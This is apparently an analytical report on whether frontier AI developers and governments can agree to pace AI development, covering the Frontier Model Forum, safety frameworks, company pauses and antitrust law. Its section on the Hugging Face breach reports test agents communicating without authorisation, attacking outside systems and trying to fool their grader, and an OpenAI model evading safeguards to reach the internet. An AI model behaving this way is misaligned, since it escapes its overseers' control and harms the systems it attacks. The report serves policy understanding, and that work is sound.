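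Employees who object to a developer's conduct may leave for another company. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products, and he joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Such a departure warns outsiders, but it leaves one fewer objector inside the company. Sometimes it also produces another competitor. A group of researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and other former OpenAI employees later founded Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. These departures have increased the number of developers that a pacing agreement would have to cover.

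A participant in an online debate about pausing AI suggested that a concrete and detailed statement from DeepMind could easily make him 75 percent confident that it had suspended frontier development, but that 95 percent would be hard to reach on its word alone. Good personal relations between chief executives might raise the 75 percent a little. If four companies are treated as independent, 75 percent confidence in each means a 32 percent chance that all four have stopped, while 95 percent confidence in each means an 81 percent chance. To reach 95 percent confidence, the companies would need evidence that does not depend on their opinion of one another, such as records of computer use or reports from embedded evaluators.

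## What have developers agreed, and have they kept to it?

Frontier developers have been making joint promises about safety since July 2023. They have agreed to exchange warnings, publish safety frameworks and let outsiders check some of their work. But by early December 2026, no two of them had announced an agreement to slow down together. Most of their promises carry no penalty if broken, and a company can usually rewrite one it finds inconvenient.

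### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to the Forum.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary. Its *FMF Information Sharing* explains that vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Threats are attempts to break into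 a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

Members can benefit from most of this information sharing without trusting one another much. A company that reports a jailbreak loses little, since the same trick may well work on its rivals' models, and it can expect warnings in return. Reporting a dangerous capability is riskier because it shows competitors how far the company's unreleased work has advanced.

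The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Outsiders have little to check this against. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies still had reasons to withhold information.

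In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies, according to a business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The three companies had a stronger common interest here, because all of them stood to lose customers to the copies. Their cooperation against outside competitors is weak evidence that they could agree to limit competition among themselves.

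### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The signatories include all the leading American developers and Zhipu AI, but not Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

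These commitments are the closest that so many developers have come to a joint promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether it has crossed them, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

Some signatories did not publish their safety frameworks on time. xAI published a draft for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took until August 2025. At the end of that year, researchers from SaferAI, a French non-profit, found twelve frameworks to assess, although 20 companies had signed. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they scored each one against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies follow them.

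Whether developers have kept their commitments is harder to assess. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but took some weeks to publish safety documentation for it. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure conduct more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used public disclosures to score 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, which the Biden administration began collecting from developers in July 2023. The average score was a little over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the parameters that anyone would need to copy a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of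 those 11 may have good security that they haven't disclosed.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. None of the eight developers got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities.

Safety frameworks now have some legal force. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can still leave its more ambitious promises out of the framework it is legally required to follow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept its own policy separate.

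### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

When OpenAI tested how often models stated false facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. It also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models.

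Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily published findings that were unflattering to themselves. But the findings concerned models already on the market, and a pacing agreement would have to cover models that rivals have not yet seen. The exercise also did not make the companies more trusting in other respects. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service. The companies hoped to cooperate again but made no standing commitment to do so.

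### Promises that depend on rivals

Several safety frameworks allow developers to depart from their commitments if a less careful competitor gains an advantage. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

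TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that OpenAI's earlier policy barred it from releasing any model above "medium" risk. In its new policy, OpenAI did not rule out releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

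Anthropic and Google DeepMind took positions similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others in the field did too.

These clauses are poorly suited to sustaining restraint, although they resemble the threat of retaliation that does so in a repeated game. A developer that neglects safety may not care whether its competitors do the same, so the threat hardly deters it. And if any developer's lapse can release all the others, the least careful developer sets the standard. Even if six developers are each 95 percent reliable, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one lapses and gives the others an excuse.

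Anthropic went further than its rivals in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, by pledging to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stopping is easiest for the company when it is well ahead, but it no longer promises to stop when a rival is close behind, which is when developers take the greatest risks in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

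Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, provided that the other leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had. Anthropic would no longer promise to slow or pause alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that the proposal would require agreed thresholds, a way to confirm that rivals had stopped and a body entitled to call a pause, none of which existed. OpenAI instead argued that week that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

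### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 made the danger seem less hypothetical. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on about 1,200 AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that nearly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. They also looked for ways to fool the system grading them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

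OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to concentrate on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

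Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped again in September, after an internal model evaded its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This time it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

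These pauses are encouraging because they show that a frontier developer can stop valuable work at short notice when it is frightened enough. They are weaker evidence that developers can coordinate. Each company was fixing faults in its own systems, which it had good reason to do whatever its rivals did, and neither asked for anything in return. Competition also continued, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the same week as OpenAI's second pause.

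### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, shortly before that pause. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI development. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as unruly as those at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023, slowing down had made little sense to him because models were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

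He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer admits such assessors on a continuing basis, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
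3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had agreed to be watched, but any slowdown still depended on others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A general slowdown could preserve that lead, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to favor one. That doesn't make the argument for a slowdown wrong, but competitors who are behind may be harder to persuade.

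The other executives' replies were supportive but not very specific. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and he added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also promised OpenAI would adopt evaluators with employee-like access. That promise committed OpenAI to openness, but not to any particular speed.

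Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy and that neither he nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. This would be a very different kind of restraint, because it would leave more of the progress inside the laboratories, hidden from rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain.

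Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support, but mentions no promise from him. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and gave Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example of what companies already do. Of the four, only Altman is known to have promised anything.

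Anthropic began carrying out its own promise within about five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, model architecture and customer data remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz praises the two companies for letting evaluators in, but judges that they have not granted full employee-like access because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

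### New proposals in November

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most concrete proposal for a joint limit. He suggested that developers measure progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test data as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.5 and 2.1, meaning each model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely continuations. OpenAI expects further major advances when the logarithm falls to around 0.68 to 0.7.

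Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain perplexity levels until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This would be a true pacing agreement with a numerical limit. He acknowledged problems with the measure. Companies calculate perplexity on different test data, and OpenAI's comes from its own internal code. A company could also stay within the limit while making its model more capable, because letting a model reason at length before it answers improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Reportedly, no other developer had accepted the proposal.

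Altman and Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's statement of 30 November. They wanted evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The Frontier Model Forum had been founded more than three years earlier, but its exchanges had evidently not given OpenAI this information, which matters most to a company deciding whether to slow down.

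Anthropic announced a slowdown the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but described voluntary measures that he hoped would become law. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It would wait longer if its work on security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) was not ready. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

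Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one.

The six-week delay is a stronger sign of willingness to pace development than the earlier pauses, because Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

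But other companies can't easily confirm that Anthropic has given anything up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is complete. Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released two new models on 9 November, so the delay affected future products and not current sales. The blog accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to match the delay would need better evidence, and Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on anyone matching it.

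### The White House accord

The US government had meanwhile brokered an agreement that all the leading American developers signed. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

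The one-page accord has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

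The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies acknowledged in the text that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. That may be why Zuckerberg, who saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, could welcome the accord as a significant positive step.

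The accord's main achievement was its coverage of American developers. The White House persuaded xAI, which had stayed outside the Forum, to accept the same written terms as its main American competitors. The table shows which companies have joined each of the three main agreements.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
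| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

Almost none of the Chinese developers closest to the frontier have joined the agreements between AI developers, although some have made separate pledges in China. They would therefore be free to race even if the signatories kept every commitment.

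For two months the signatories had no published timetable. On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the required controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has named an auditor or announced a process, but it will be much harder for them to judge whether the controls are adequate, because the minimum standards are internal. The accord sets no penalty for missing either date.

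## Does competition law let developers slow down together?

Any frontier developer may slow down on its own for any reason. Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, becomes an obstacle when rivals agree to slow down together. American law broadly allows developers to share safety information, but an agreement on the pace of development is close to what Congress wrote the law to prevent.

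### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section covers only agreements between separate parties, so a company that acts alone does not break it.

Agreements between rivals to fix prices, share out customers or jointly cut output are illegal per se if they have no purpose beyond limiting competition, which means the companies cannot defend them by arguing that the public gained. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply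 that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

AI developers compete largely by releasing better models sooner. A joint limit on output or release dates removes that competition, and customers wait longer for something they would have bought. By contrast, when a company sends a rival the details of an attack, both remain free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Enforcers have challenged agreements to delay technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American car makers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it.

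A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restrains competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The justices held that nobody can defend a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful, and left such arguments to Congress.

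The argument for pacing is similar, since it starts from the claim that competition makes companies move dangerously fast. Developers could answer that safety is part of a product's quality, so customers gain from a delay. That is more convincing for a fault that exposes customers' data than for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who were never customers. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the business lobby, thought the engineers' case might stop courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

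The penalties give companies reason to be careful. Executives who join an unlawful agreement can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for plain cartels. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each participant is liable for the whole amount. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, they would lose $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million. The largest developers could afford that, but the prospect of years of litigation and searches through their private messages may deter them more.

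European Union law is more explicit, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on technical development as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Companies can defend an agreement that brings progress and shares the benefits with consumers, but only if its restrictions are indispensable and leave some competition. In a discussion of pricing algorithms reported in Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a Commission official said that enforcers need not prove a formal agreement if they can show concerted practices or an exchange of information. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology,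 so including Chinese developers would not avoid the problem.

### Three agreements that developers might make

Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that defeats the safeguards on its own models and probably on others, and sends the prompt and a possible fix to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little harm, because every recipient still competes as before and its customers are safer. The legal risk grows if the message also reveals when Anthropic plans to release its next model, or if the recipients agree not to release anything until all of them have installed the fix. Excluding smaller companies from the exchange could also create legal risk if it left them unable to protect their products.

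A common test before release is harder to judge. If developers design a test together and each publishes its results, customers can compare models, which helps competition. That is why courts generally apply the rule of reason to industry standards. They also know that established companies can write a standard to keep others out. OpenAI could easily afford a test that costs $5 million to run, but the expense could put a small competitor out of business. A test that no open-weight model could pass would exclude all open-weight competitors. A promise not to release any model that fails restricts developers further, because each company gives up a decision it would otherwise make for itself.

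The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to develop common standards of this kind. The government's role in the accord may make prosecution unlikely, but it does not make their conduct lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The signatories would be safest if they published the test, let outsiders help design it, and each decided independently what to do about a bad result.

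An agreement to delay training by six months carries by far the most legal risk. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to start their next large training runs before an agreed date, they would be limiting the main thing on which they compete. A court might condemn the agreement outright, or it might decline to because judges do that only with kinds of agreement they know well, and they have never ruled on a pause in AI training. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to explain how reducing competition in model development had helped competition, and the engineers' case rules out the most natural answer, that competition was making AI less safe.

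Their best defence would be that the delay was a small part of a larger project that benefits customers, such as a joint programme to repair a weakness in all their models. A two-week wait for a shared repair would fit that description much better than a six-month wait for safety research in general. If companies privately agreed to Pachocki's perplexity limit, it would raise the same difficulty as a delay, because it would cap the quality of their products.

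The law therefore favours the forms of restraint that are hardest to sustain. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November without asking for anything in return, and deciding alone in this way is legally safe. An offer to wait six months if OpenAI did the same would work better in a repeated game, but it would also invite OpenAI to make an agreement that may be illegal.

Companies are allowed to watch their competitors and respond to them. If Google saw Anthropic slow down and independently chose to do the same, the similarity alone would not be an offence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such independent responses may be enough for both to slow down when racing is very dangerous. The law is an obstacle mainly when the danger is moderate and each company needs some assurance about the other. A frank conversation could provide that assurance, but a plaintiff could later use the conversation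 as evidence of a conspiracy.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable.

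The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the replies to it. They say it began in July, when senior employees of several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, opposes joint restraint on safety grounds, arguing that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control its safety through private deals.

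An agreement can break competition law even if it is unsigned and made in public. One company can propose a plan and others can accept it through their words or conduct. But since a 2007 US Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs whose case rests on companies' similar behaviour have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Useful facts include private meetings, matching promises, and actions that would make no business sense unless competitors did the same.

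By that standard, the public record gives the plaintiffs some evidence, but not much. Altman's reply is their best evidence, because he accepted a specific proposal and promised to match it. But that proposal was for embedded evaluators and did not limit anyone's speed. Musk said he agreed but later said research was unlikely to slow. Neither the essay nor any of the replies named a date, a rate or a model that the companies would hold back, and Anthropic released a new model four days after the suit began. Private messages could change this assessment if the case goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

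The July letter is even weaker evidence. In it, employees asked the US government to act, and American courts generally protect joint requests to government from antitrust claims, even when granting them would hurt competition. The plaintiffs can still use the letter to suggest a motive. Its signatories wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company from slowing down alone, so a company that did slow down might have had some assurance from its rivals.

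Even if the subscribers prove an agreement, they have to show that it harmed them. That means estimating how good ChatGPT or Claude would have been without the agreement, which will be difficult because most of the pauses so far had other explanations, such as security failures.

The early dispute has been over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to private arbitration. The subscribers asked the judge to refuse, as Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling, the latest reported, does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

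Some of the same companies are also being sued for developing AI too fast. On 12 November four non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen, asked a Californian state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers a wide range of unlawful business conduct. If the organisations won, the companies would have to stop under a court order and would not need an agreement with one another.

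### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate discussions between laboratories, "or at least enable" them, and asked for a limited waiver from antitrust law. Officials would not have to take part in the talks themselves. Altman thought companies did not need to wait for a waiver. He is probably right about embedded evaluators, since each developer can decide on its own to admit them, but agreeing to limit speed without a waiver would be much riskier.

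The companies have since gone further and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An antitrust exemption permits agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid, and only Congress can create one. A limited exemption that let the companies discuss test results for a year, with officials in the room, would give them little chance to exploit their customers, but a general permission to agree on when to release new models would let them protect their profits as well as the public.

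Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, suspects that AI developers seeking an antitrust exemption want to protect themselves from new competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

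The Justice Department has been more welcoming but has not offered an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs its Antitrust Division, said in September that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". His successor may disagree. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

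Two enforcers from the Biden administration also oppose an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

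Kanter's position is sound for sharing vulnerabilities, but for pacing it assumes that a company can slow down alone, which is the point in dispute. The July signatories wanted help because they believed that no company could do so without too great a disadvantage. If they are wrong, each developer can take the time it needs, and an exemption would mainly weaken competition. If they are right, telling each company to act responsibly by itself leaves it facing the same disadvantage. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company would admit evaluators by itself but thought the other parts of pacing had to apply across the industry. Anthropic also delayed for six weeks, so it was willing to do a little more than that alone.

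Most of the unnamed specialists in the Chamber of Commerce's survey rejected an exemption, and many of them preferred guidance from the agencies. They feared that Congress would write a rule that soon became outdated, and one pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One opponent of an exemption thought government should instead regulate frontier models in advance, because developers had shown that their own incentives were not enough.

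### What companies can do under existing law

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have not yet carried out. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The process can take months, though in the spring of 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. The department can change its position after issuing a favourable letter, and the letter does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. It could help to persuade a judge, but it could not have prevented a suit like the one in September.

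The closest model for AI is a statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information. Companies had worried that warning a competitor about an attack could break antitrust law. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise concerns. They meant exchanges of technical material, such as signs of an intrusion, the signatures of malicious software and ways of blocking it, as distinct from information about prices, costs, output or business plans. Woodward alluded to the statement when he invited developers to come forward, and his department was reportedly considering an updated version.

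Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The Act does not permit them to exchange information about future competitive planning. Its original term ended in 2025, and it has since depended on extensions.

The 2014 statement does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace. A warning about a jailbreak fits it well, but a training schedule, a release date or a cap on capability is much closer to output and business plans. Some safety information falls into both categories. If a developer warns its rivals that its unreleased model can escape from standard test environments, they need the warning to protect their own systems, but they also learn how far ahead the developer is. A cautious lawyer might advise against sending it, which may be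 one reason OpenAI knew so little in November about how other laboratories were managing their risks. An agreement would also need checks, which could more easily be lawful if an independent evaluator told the other companies only whether each was complying.

Other laws protect some kinds of cooperation more. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, companies that register a joint research venture with the authorities can limit any damages to actual losses, rather than three times those losses. A shared laboratory for testing models might qualify, but the law on such ventures does not generally protect terms that restrict a member's separate research.

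The Defense Production Act of 1950 might cover an agreement to slow development. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, under official supervision, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Applying it to a slowdown in AI would be new, and opponents could argue that slowing American developers weakens national defence. The president would also have to support the slowdown.

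A law that set the pace would remove the need for any agreement between companies. If Congress adopted the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November, every developer in the country would have to obey, including those that never supported it. Competitors may lobby together for such a law without breaking the Sherman Act.

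## What have governments agreed on AI, and what holds them back?

An American law would not bind developers in China, so covering both countries would take an agreement between governments. Governments have signed many agreements on AI since 2023, but none limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop one.

### Declarations, a convention and a UN panel

Most of these texts are declarations without legal force. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further, promising to work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. China attended but did not sign. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds.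 China signed the summit's statement, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

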